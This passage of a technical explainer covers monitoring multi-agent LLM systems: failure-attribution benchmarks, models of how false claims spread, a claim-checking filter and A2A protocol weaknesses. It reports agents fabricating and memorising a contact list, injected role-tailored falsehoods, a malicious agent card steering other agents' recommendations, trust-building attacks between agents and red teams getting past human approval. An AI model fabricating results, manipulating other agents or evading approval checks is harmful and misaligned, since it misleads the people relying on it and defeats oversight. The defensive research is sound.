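Once a company knows a task failed, it can ask a language model to read the trace and find the cause. Researchers call this failure attribution. Their standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. For each run, experts marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

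The decisive step often comes well before the visible failure. In one of the runs, agents had to count the films that two box-office rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. Another misread it at step 16, the decisive step, and left out *Demon Slayer*, so the total given at step 19 was wrong.

The simplest method is to give a model the whole log and ask which agent was at fault. More elaborate methods first work out which steps used which earlier results. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace inputs backward from the wrong answer, look separately for loops, and ask whether fixing each suspected error would have made the run succeed. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) map these dependencies across the whole run, working piece by piece when the run is long. The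 table gives results on all 184 runs. Liao and colleagues report results for two groups of runs separately, so the first three rows are averages weighted by group size.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 24% | 14% |
| Whole log in one prompt, as reported by Liao and colleagues | 56% | 12.5% |
| Liao and colleagues' method, with GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| Whole log in one prompt, with three 2026 models | 62% | 15–18% |
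| Deng and colleagues' method, with the same three models | 69–72% | 49–53% |

With a plain prompt, newer models still do little better than chance at naming the exact step at fault. The improvement has come from mapping the run first. Newer models are not always better at that either. Liao and colleagues got worse results from three open-weight models than from the much older GPT-4o.

An investigator who will read the surrounding lines anyway may not need the exact step. Deng and colleagues also counted answers within three steps of the right one. Their method reached 69–72% on that measure and the plain prompt 61–73%, so the plain prompt leads an investigator to the right part of the log about as often. The more precise diagnoses seem useful for automatic repair. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a system that writes lessons for an agent from its earlier runs, accuracy on later tasks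 was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own analysis.

Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a larger benchmark with 12,326 failures. Each failure comes from replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting one error, so the cause is known without anyone having to judge it. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 76–80% of the time, and even the plain prompt reached 68–72%. Part of the difference is probably because an inserted error is a single, definite cause, while natural failures are often messier.

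All of these tests start with a run already known to have failed, so failure attribution is a tool for audits and could not have prevented the double payment.

### The value of recording what each agent read

Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not what they were given to read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this isn't enough to identify the cause reliably in at least 21% of its cases. An agent's output is the same whether it made up a wrong figure or copied it accurately from a bad input.

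One study collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's inputs, its instructions and the design of the system. With these complete records, the study's best method for reading a fixed record named the right agent 66% of the time and the exact step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the system description, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step, to check whether a correction would have changed the outcome, raised step accuracy to 33%.

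These figures come from tests in which the method also received the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy with the full record dropped to 26%, which is closer to what a company should expect, since it usually won't have the answer either. OpenTelemetry's default settings would give an investigator less information than any of the tested conditions, because they record neither inputs nor outputs.

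### Failures without a single decisive step

Scores are low partly because the question can have more than one reasonable answer. Correcting any of several steps would have prevented the double payment. For example, the intake agent could have mentioned the earlier payment, or the orchestrator could have asked how much the company still owed. Who&When's rule is to choose the earliest such step, which makes scoring possible but is only a convention. Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it, because the run could still have recovered until then. If the company had told the payments agent to check for earlier payments, their rule would put that agent at fault for the same transfer.

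In other runs, no single correction would be enough. Suppose the company has already paid the hotel and an agent has also sent the refund to the wrong employee. Fixing only one mistake still leaves a bad payment. *DCFA* (2026) handles such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This requires measuring how bad a failure is, and it still identifies only one of the two faulty steps.

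Experts also disagree about what the agents should have done. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs. The specialists differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one of the paper's examples, one reader expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code, so each would point to a different step as the one where the run went wrong.

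In and colleagues conclude that models are better at this task than Who&When suggests. When they asked a model several times, its answers matched the views of different experts. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, though a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass. They suggest ranking steps by how many readers flag them and starting repairs with those that everyone flags.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the trace. In the expense system, every agent followed its instructions, and the mistake was in the instructions the company wrote. A method that must select one step as the cause will still select one. Design problems, many of them like this one, are the largest category in the Berkeley study of failed runs.

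### Checking messages against a formal protocol

Researchers worked on monitoring groups of agents long before language models existed. Their agents exchanged messages in fixed formats, with each message labeled as a request, an agreement, a refusal or a statement of fact. An engineer could write the permitted sequences as a formal protocol, and a small program then checked each message against the protocol as it arrived, a technique called runtime verification.

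For the expense system, the protocol might allow a payment only after the records agent has sent an "amount owed" message with the same claim number and sum. The checking program keeps a list of claims and the messages received for each. If the orchestrator requests a payment and the "amount owed" message is missing, the program blocks the payment. The program needs no baseline or training data, and it never misreads a message, so any mistakes come from the protocol.

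Free text removes that certainty, because something has to decide what "approved" means before the program can apply its rule. A language model can do this, but then the check is only as reliable as the model's interpretation, and the false alarms return.

The older method still works wherever agents have to use a fixed format, such as in tool calls. However loosely the agents talk to one another, the payments agent must eventually send the bank an account number and an amount, and ordinary software can refuse the transfer unless an earlier tool call found an unpaid invoice for that sum. This check would have stopped the double payment without having to interpret the agents' conversation. Someone has to write such a rule for every action that matters, so the method suits a company with a few dangerous tools better than one whose agents do many kinds of work.

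### Reviewers and the cost of keeping messages

Most of these methods end with a person who reads the alarm and decides what to do. In the earlier example, that person would see about 1,000 alarms a month, nine of them real. A reviewer who dismissed them all without reading would be right 99% of the time. The planted errors that Reid and colleagues suggest would help reveal whether a reviewer is doing this.

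Better training for reviewers won't fully solve this. In the study by In and colleagues, specialists who had professional experience with AI systems and had passed an interview and a trial still often disagreed about which steps were at fault. Reviewers can do more if software groups the alarms first, so that 400 alarms from one faulty update become one item. The company can also reserve human attention for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, and accept that nobody will read most of the rest.

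Reviewers need the message text to judge an alarm, but OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default because messages are often sensitive and large, and because regulations may restrict who can see them. In the expense system, a claim may include a medical receipt, a lawyer's invoice, or a hotel bill that shows where an employee slept and on which nights. Only a few people may have access to these documents in that system, but every engineer who repairs the software may be able to read a trace that contains them.

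Traces also store multiple copies of the same data, because each call to a model includes the conversation so far. A bill that passes through several calls can end up in the log several times. If the employee later asks the company to delete it, the company has to find every copy.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. Wang advises companies to decide before they start recording what they will filter, how long they will keep the text and who may retrieve it. A short retention period limits the damage from a leak, but some failures take a long time to surface. If the company deletes message text after 30 days and an annual audit later finds the double payment, the trace will still show the four agents and the time of the transfer, but not the word "approved" or the hotel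 bill.

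## How one false statement spreads through a team of agents

In May 2025 the agents in the AI Village set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They lost four days of preparation to a contact list that o3 had invented. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had named its empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

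By then the false belief no longer depended on o3's message, because there was a file with a plausible name and the agents had written the belief in their notes. Agents in the Village run for about two hours a day and rely on memories they write themselves. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records an organizer telling them that one of them had probably hallucinated the lost sign-ups "and then you all recorded it to your memory". Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes why such notes are hard to correct. Within a session an agent can check its log of actions, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as true.

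A monitor with access to the file system could have seen that the file was empty and that Sonnet had created it just after o3's request. But people already knew the list was fictional, and they responded by posting messages, which changed neither the file nor the notes.

Other information didn't spread. Gemini emailed its artwork for the story to every agent, and they all ignored it. AI Digest is still exploring why only some things enter the agents' collective memory.

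### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim in a team of agents much like an infection. They follow one claim at a time through a series of rounds, in which agents read one another's messages and write their own. The model has four ingredients:

- *s*ᵢ, the adoption probability, is the chance that agent *i* currently relies on the claim. An agent that quotes the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it, while an agent that acts on it without repeating it has.
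- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that one agent that has adopted the claim gets one reader to adopt it in a single round.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a round because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks a source.
- *A*, the communication matrix, is a table of who reads whom. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 if it doesn't.

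The coverage, *S*, is the average of *s* over all the agents. Xie and colleagues call it false consensus when *S* stays above a chosen level for several rounds in a row.

An agent that hasn't adopted the claim avoids it in a given round only if every agent it reads fails to pass it on. If those attempts are independent, the chance of avoiding it is a product, and the rule for the next round is

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

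The part before the plus sign is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The rest is the chance that it newly adopts the claim.

Early on, every *s* is small. The factor 1 − *s*ᵢ is then close to 1, and the square bracket is close to the plain sum β Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ, because products of two small numbers hardly matter. That leaves a linear rule, with *I* for the identity matrix:

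*s*(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) *I* + β*A*] *s*(*t*)

Every round multiplies *s* by the same matrix, so the long-run growth factor is that matrix's largest eigenvalue, 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). Here ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of *A*, meaning the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The error grows if the factor is above 1, which is the same as

βρ(*A*) > δ

The spectral radius measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. It is 4 when five agents all read each other, and 2 when four workers exchange messages only with a hub.

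### Two rounds with three agents

Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for "mesh" teams, in which all agents read one another's messages. Suppose a mesh of three agents starts with one that has adopted a false claim and two that have not.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3, each | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.370 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0.957 | 0.643 | 0.748 |

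The probability that agent 2 held the claim in round 1 and keeps it in round 2 is 0.975 × 0.37 = 0.361. The probability that it newly adopts the claim in round 2 is 0.63 × [1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975)(1 − 0.37 × 0.37)] = 0.282. Agent 2 therefore holds the claim after round 2 with probability 0.643. The spectral radius ρ(*A*) for three agents is 2, so βρ(*A*) is 0.37 × 2 = 0.74, about 30 times δ, which is 0.025.

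Xie and colleagues got these numbers from five agents that passed around a random codeword, and they counted an agent as infected when it repeated the codeword exactly. The fitted β is therefore the rate at which agents copy a meaningless codeword, not the rate at which they come to believe something. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of real false claims, one mesh gave almost the same β (0.363) and another gave 0.27. The model fitted these logs less closely, with a mean squared error of 0.029 across frameworks, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 17 percentage points in coverage.

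The threshold also doesn't help much in choosing between designs. In all the fits for unprotected teams, β is at least 0.22 and δ is at most 0.1, so even two agents that read each other are above the threshold. A team would need far better self-correction than any of these teams had before changing the layout of its links could bring it below the threshold.

### Why a one-way chain passes the test and still fails

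The condition is misleadingly reassuring for a chain in which each agent reads only the one before it. The matrix *A* then has ones just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it moves the error one place down the chain, so after five multiplications the error has moved past the end of a five-agent chain. All the eigenvalues are zero, so ρ(*A*) is zero, and β × 0 can never exceed δ, however readily the agents accept false statements.

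Yet in the codeword test a five-agent chain reached a coverage of 0.92. The spectral radius describes growth that can continue indefinitely, which requires a loop that can bring an error back to agents who influenced its source. A chain has no loop, but an error can still pass down it once, and the last agent may be the one that sends the money. With the fitted chain value of β = 0.92 and one attempt per handoff, an error survives four handoffs with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

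Xie and colleagues themselves call their risk indicator a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

### Tests on six frameworks

The researchers built small teams of agents in six widely used frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes, and CrewAI and LangGraph with a central hub. In one experiment, they put an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions and checked whether the other agents adopted it. In five frameworks, every agent did in every run, and in LangChain an average of 89% did. The notice spread even in the teams that included a reviewer.

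That result is not very surprising, since agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions. The effect of the error's position was more informative. In LangGraph, an error planted in the hub reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7%. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. In the expense system the hub is the orchestrator, so a company that can check only one agent's messages should probably check the orchestrator's.

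In another experiment, researchers inserted one false message among those the agents exchanged, as an outsider might through a document or a web page. The tasks were data analysis, competition mathematics and science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and wording. Plainly worded falsehoods reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in every combination except MetaGPT on mathematics, where they did so in 47%. When the researchers phrased the claim to suit the role of the agent that received it, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

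Wording therefore mattered more than the shape of the network, at least among these six. CrewAI and LangGraph are both built around a hub, but LangGraph let nearly all the well-phrased claims through. This is a problem for a monitor that looks for out-of-place messages, because the false claims that spread best were the ones that resembled the messages around them.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. On average, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work when they intervened at step 2 and 3.9 when they intervened at step 6. But this measure counts only what happened before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections worked perfectly. The four-day search in the AI Village is better evidence that late correction is hard, though it is only one case.

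### A filter that checks claims before delivery

To stop the spread, Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and holds each message until it has checked it. The language model GPT-4o-mini first splits the message into claims small enough to check one at a time. A much smaller model then compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. The record also stores where each confirmed claim came from and which others support or contradict it.

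The program lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program sends the message back to its author with the rejected claim, the conflicting evidence and a request for a rewrite. The researchers call this rollback. After a set number of failed attempts, the program removes the claim and delivers the rest of the message so the team doesn't get stuck.

In real logs, most claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The filter has three modes for these claims. Speed mode delivers them labeled as uncertain and keeps them out of the confirmed record. Balanced mode verifies them if they come from an influential agent, such as one that summarizes for the others. Strict mode verifies all of them, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

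The table shows results averaged over three frameworks and over both plain and role-suited falsehoods. A run is contained if the final result does not include the false claim, and usable if it also completes the task. Vendors charge for models by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word.

| Defense | Contained | Contained and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
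|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent rereads its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control over which agent may call which | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail, an existing guardrail, replaces a suspicious message with a placeholder. This contained most falsehoods but left the next agent with little to work with. On AutoGen, with one type of role-suited wording, AGrail contained 89% of falsehoods but no run produced a usable result, so a company that measured only containment would miss the failure.

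Strict used 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed for five more usable results per hundred, which is hard to justify for routine work. Containment was also weaker than average on LangGraph with role-suited wording, where Speed contained only 58% of one type of claim and all three modes contained 77% of the other.

The most useful result for anyone setting up a monitor is that detecting false claims barely helped when the filter didn't act on them. With detection on but blocking and rollback turned off, the filter found false claims but let the other agents read them. It contained 3.1% of the falsehoods, compared with 2.2% for no defense, and used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected team. The filter contained 14% without detection, and 40% without the step that splits messages into claims, though the 40% figure came from results that varied widely from run to run.

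### What the filter would miss

The researchers planted the errors themselves, so every run had one false claim with a known correct answer. The tasks were short, and the teams had at most four agents. Errors have the most time to become established in files during long projects with many tools, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

The filter's own models were small, and the one that does the first comparison was right on 71% of hand-labeled claims. It rarely made the dangerous mistake of approving an unsupported claim (2.3% of them), whereas GPT-4o-mini approved 20.5%. A larger version of the comparison model approved none, so this part should be easy to improve.

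The Lisbon hotel was paid twice because the intake agent left out a line. Better models wouldn't have prevented this, and a filter that checks statements wouldn't have caught it, because every claim in the agents' messages was true.

The contact list would have been a fairer test. A verification step that opened the file would have found it empty, but one that searched for the file's name would have confirmed that the list existed. The filter would also have to cover files and memory notes as well as messages. (Goals can spread between agents too, as they did at OpenAI in 2026, and no knowledge base can show that a goal is false.)

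### When later agents correct the error

False claims don't always spread from one agent to the next. If they did, adding agents to a task would nearly always make the result worse. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes of a handoff. The receiving agent can adopt an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

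*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often corrected errors passed to them by other agents. The researchers had chains of two or three models write about ten subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire, with each model revising what came before. The models made the errors on their own. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Of the individual claims the researchers followed from one agent to the next, 35% were corrected, 19% were weakened, 21% were errors that survived unchanged, and 7% were errors that got worse.

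Some of that improvement came from deleting claims. About 11% of the claims disappeared, and in 4% of cases an agent damaged or removed a correct claim. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

Which model wrote last could also account for a good part of the drop. The published averages imply that in the main runs, GPT-5.3, which had the most unsupported content, always wrote first, and Llama 3, which had the least, always wrote third. In separate runs with other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. Both scores are better than the 0.417 for a single agent, so revision probably helped, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

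In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a single handoff by giving a model a question and the evidence needed to answer it, with or without a draft answer from another model. Correct drafts helped, but of 2,667 questions that a model answered correctly without a draft, it got 297 (11%) wrong after seeing one. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. The researchers checked 82 of these reversals by hand and found that the model had copied the draft's specific wrong answer in 77 of them.

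Labeling the draft as unverified tool output made no clear difference, and neither did telling the model to prioritize the evidence. Letting the model answer first and read the draft afterward didn't help either. Telling it exactly where the draft was wrong helped most, while a general warning helped less. This favors Xie and colleagues' rollback design, in which the filter returns the specific claim along with the evidence against it.

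Deleting suspicious messages is riskier. Gong and colleagues found that removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task, while removing a correct one lowered it by 21 to 25. For deletion to help more than it hurts, about 66% of the drafts a detector deletes would have to be wrong on database queries, and about 94% on one set of multi-step questions. In the earlier expense-claim calculation, less than 1% of the detector's alarms were real, so it would do a lot of damage if it deleted messages automatically.

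Errors spread to whole teams in one study and shrank in another, most likely because the studies used different kinds of claims. A model that reads a false sentence about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training. But its training doesn't help it check a notice that a data source has moved, or another agent's claim that a list of 93 contacts exists. Most of what agents tell each other inside a company is of this second kind, so later agents will probably correct errors less often there than in tests on general knowledge, unless they can look things up.

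### How many agents should read each message

An agent linked to more agents has more answers to compare, but also more chances to pick up an error. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can make its agents reliable while limiting the spread of errors. In the paper's example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote of its answer and its neighbors' answers. An agent needs 16 neighbors for that vote to be right 90% of the time.

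An error spreads if each agent that adopts it leads, on average, more than one other agent to adopt it. Suppose an agent sends the error over each link an average of 0.12 times before correcting itself, and the recipient adopts it one time in three. Each link then adds 0.04 new adopters, so the error dies out if agents have fewer than 25 neighbors. If agents need at least 16 neighbors to be accurate enough, anything from 16 to 24 works. But if recipients adopt the error two times in three, agents can have at most 12 neighbors, and no network is both accurate enough and safe. If agents instead divide a fixed amount of communication among their neighbors, each added link reduces how much the others carry, and the threshold no longer depends on the number of links.

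The vote assumes that the agents' answers are independent, but copies of one model that have read the same false note don't answer independently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that repetition of a claim can be mistaken for agreement between separate sources.

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model Grok 4.3. When each agent had two neighbors, an average of 0.67 neighbors accepted a planted error in the first round. With five neighbors, the average was 1.67. In both cases one third of the exposed neighbors accepted the error, but the design guaranteed this. Each agent saw reliability scores for its own information and for its neighbor's report, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The test confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it doesn't show how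 readily an agent would believe a false claim without a score attached.

### Telling adoption from a report of someone else's error

A monitor that counts how often a false claim appears can also count messages that only report the error. In an early version of *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) reported that letting three travel-planning agents read all of each other's output spread false information among them. Rodrigues has since withdrawn that claim. The LLM judge may have counted agents as hallucinating when they only reported a teammate's error, and nobody can check because those runs saved the judge's summaries but not the agents' outputs.

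A later set of runs did save the outputs. The judge was told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it could count an agent that wrote "the booking agent has the wrong city" as hallucinating. The error score was 0.289 when the agents worked separately and 0.554 when they read everything. Rodrigues then had three other models label whether each output asserted the false value or attributed it to someone else. When only assertions counted as errors, the difference disappeared. Of 50 outputs by agents that had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none adopted it. However, the agents had been told to point out discrepancies, people have not yet checked the labels, and a few later comparisons found a small increase. Still, if a company had used this judge as a monitor, many of its alarms would have been about agents that had caught the mistake.

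Xie and colleagues left out rejected mentions when they tracked false claims, though their codeword test counted every exact repetition.

Another approach is to measure how each agent reacts to an error before relying on the team. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same question-answering tasks with and without a planted error and recorded how much each agent's output changed when its input did. They combined these measurements along the links between agents to predict the effect on the final answer. Across six ways of arranging the agents, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that ignored the individual agents. The researchers also used a related score to find the agent with the most serious weakness and gave it retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage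 points over teams without retrieval, while token use rose by 16%. A company could test the expense system similarly by submitting the same claim with and without a planted error and noting which of the four agents passes the error on.

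## The Agent2Agent protocol and what its messages show a monitor

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for requests and replies between agents. The four expense-claim agents would need a common format like this if human resources ran the records agent on its own servers and finance ran the other three. If all four ran inside one program, a handoff would just be a function call.

Google released A2A in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

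### One delegated task from discovery to result

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, reduces the standard to four objects:

- An agent card is a file that describes an agent. It gives the agent's name, skills and network address, and the ways to log in.
- A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and a state, such as "working".
- A message is one turn in a conversation. It can contain text, files, links or structured data.
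- An artifact is something the task produced, such as a document or a table.

A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause when the agent needs permission or more information. A separate context identifier groups related tasks and messages into one conversation.

The table follows the approval check for the Lisbon trip, using the sequence in the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

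| Step | What passes between the orchestrator and the records agent | What a monitor of that traffic can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The records agent's card, which lists the skill "find travel approvals" | Whether the agent is any good at it |
| Login | A credential that the human resources server accepts | Which employee's claim started the work |
| Request | "Did a manager approve the Lisbon trip?" | Why the orchestrator didn't ask how much the company owed |
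| Work | The task's state, first "submitted" and then "working" | The database search and the model's reasoning |
| Question | "Input required: which employee?", then the name | What the agent remembers from earlier conversations |
| Result | "Completed", with the artifact "approved" | That the manager approved a trip, not a bill |

The designers left reasoning, memory and tools out of the protocol on purpose. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman et al., 2026) points out that this lets agents from different vendors cooperate without exposing how they work, but also keeps the client from checking what the other agent did with a task.

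This is a smaller problem inside one company. If the two departments share their logs, an investigator can use the task identifier to match the records agent's tool calls to the A2A traffic.

### How A2A differs from the Model Context Protocol

To search the trip database, the records agent might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. MCP is often used together with A2A, which finance's orchestrator would use to reach the records agent.

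One practical way to tell MCP from A2A is by which side interprets the data. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company, that uses both. An MCP server returns rows from a database, and the requesting agent decides what they mean. With A2A, the answering agent has already chosen the tables and decided what a term such as "active customer" covers.

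For the Lisbon claim, the MCP log would contain the manager's March approval, including the trip dates. The A2A log would contain only "approved". An investigator needs both to see how the meaning changed, but Ghumare notes that companies instrument the two layers separately. The guide recommends putting A2A's task and context identifiers in the trace records from the start.

eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* describes MCP sessions as generally stateless, so each tool call is independent, while A2A agents can hold a conversation over many turns. A monitor of A2A traffic therefore has to read whole conversations.

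There is still little research that directly compares agent protocols. Lotfi and colleagues mention one comparison of the threats to A2A, MCP and two other protocols, but it relied on a literature review instead of tests or an analysis of the specifications.

### Gaps in a log of A2A traffic

The specification requires encryption in production, so a device that only captures network traffic could record little beyond addresses, times and message sizes. To read the text, a monitor has to run alongside one of the agents or at a gateway, a program that all the traffic passes through.

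Even there, a monitor can miss things. An agent may answer a simple request with a single message and never create a task, so a monitor that works from a list of tasks would miss the exchange. A result may contain a link instead of a file, which somebody then has to open. For long jobs, the agent can send its result later over a new connection, to an address that the client supplied, so a monitor that recorded only the first connection would miss the result.

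If the payments agent needs a person's approval, it sets its task to "authorization required" and explains why. The approval normally arrives outside A2A, and the agent may continue at once without another A2A message. This leaves another gap in the log, which then shows that the task stopped and restarted but not who approved it.

A2A traffic shows some failures that the agents miss. At Eon, an error from a remote agent often arrived with no text in it, and the software dropped it before the orchestrator's model could read it. The model then gave the user a made-up answer based on whatever it already had. A monitor could catch this with a simple rule that flags any answer that follows an unresolved error. Eon instead added text to every error, but at first this made the orchestrator keep citing one old error in later turns.

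A monitor can also use fixed rules to check the order of events. For example, a finished task can't accept another message, and software that follows version 1.0 rejects replies that arrive in the wrong order. As with the older formal protocols, these rules cover only the structure around the text.

The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that agents log failed logins and refused requests and watch for unusual patterns, such as a burst of new tasks or many cancellations. It forbids personal data in logs unless the data is necessary and properly protected. This will affect any company that wants to keep the text of messages containing personal data, such as employees' hotel bills.

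### Why a valid login proves so little

A login identifies the program that sent a request. The human resources server can confirm that finance's orchestrator sent the question about Lisbon, but nothing in the protocol identifies the employee who filed the claim. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* also distinguishes the service that makes a call from the person it acts for. In a longer chain, each agent can identify only the agent that called it directly.

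Eon needed to know which user was asking, because its definitions vary by team and region. Its engineers put the user's identity inside the context identifier and had the remote agent read it from there. Schifter says this works because Eon controls both the client and the remote agent. The specification discourages clients from creating their own context identifiers unless they know how the server will handle them.

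The server also has to check whether each caller is allowed to do what it asks, but the protocol leaves the rules to whoever runs the server. If the payments agent's rule is to pay whatever the orchestrator approves, the double payment was authorized. Loose rules are more dangerous when agents can use each other's permissions, as ServiceNow's agents could.

A valid login also can't show whether a message is false or, like the records agent's "approved", true but misleading.

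### Weaknesses in the design

Lotfi and colleagues looked for problems that would remain even if every agent followed every rule and used every optional protection. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 short statements, and then into a map of 37 states and the 76 permitted moves between them. A model searched the map for permitted sequences of moves that would break one of the protocol's own security goals. It proposed 17. An automated check accepted 16, and 11 remained after the researchers reviewed them by hand. A language model given only the specification, without the map, proposed nine problems, all of them wrong.

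Three of the 11 matter most for a monitor:

- Agents have no standard way to pass on the identity of whoever started a chain of requests. A person asked to approve something may not be able to tell which agent wants the approval.
- A conversation has no designated owner, so a server could follow every rule and still let one client into another client's conversation.
- Agents describe their own skills, and nobody has to verify the descriptions.

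Others concern intervention. For example, a stream of updates may continue after the client has lost its access, and a paused task has no time limit. A request to cancel a task may also fail, so an operator who sees something wrong in the traffic needs another way to stop the agent, such as revoking its credentials for the bank.

The researchers reported the first two problems to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes. For the first problem, the researchers propose a signed token that names the original requester and each agent in the chain. They also built small formal models of all three problems. In each model, the problem occurred with A2A's existing protections and disappeared once they added their fix. These results are good evidence that the fixes would work as designed, but they don't show how many real systems have the problems.

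Some defenders think the specification already covers part of this. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that servers must check authorization on every operation and that a card can list the permissions each skill needs. A carefully configured server would therefore keep strangers out of other people's conversations. But each server defines its own limits, so a carelessly configured one could let strangers in and still comply with the specification. A company that runs its own servers can prevent this by assigning every conversation an owner.

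In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated that a malicious agent can use a long conversation to gain another agent's trust. The malicious agent can adapt as it goes, which gives it more chances to mislead the other agent than a single document would. Unit 42 stresses that this isn't a flaw in A2A, since it could happen with any protocol that keeps a record of earlier turns.

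HEAL Security describes these cases as proofs of concept and notes that users never see the extra exchanges. A monitor that logs every turn would record them, and might flag a lookup that took twelve messages instead of the usual two. The recommended defenses include human approval for sensitive actions, though Microsoft's red team often got around it.

### How many agents use A2A, and how many misuse it

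The Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organizations back A2A and lists production uses at companies such as Huawei. An organization can back the standard without using it, and the announcement gives no figures for traffic or the number of agents.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counted public agents by checking 36.1 million internet domains for an agent card at the standard address. It found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently rated all the cards and agreed on 300. After discussing the other 10, they rated 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained a message to other agents that its own agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain questions about cryptocurrency.

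These ratings cover only what the cards said, since nobody tested how the agents behaved. The count is also probably too low. The researchers accepted only cards with all the fields that version 1.0 requires, and cards in the older format usually lack one of them. (Eon was still using the older version in August 2026.)

More importantly, a company has no reason to publish cards for agents that only its own departments use, so the survey can't show how common A2A is inside organizations. There seems to be no public measurement of that, or of how often anyone has attacked or misused A2A there, and the security work so far shows only what could go wrong.

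### Signed cards, gateways and structured replies

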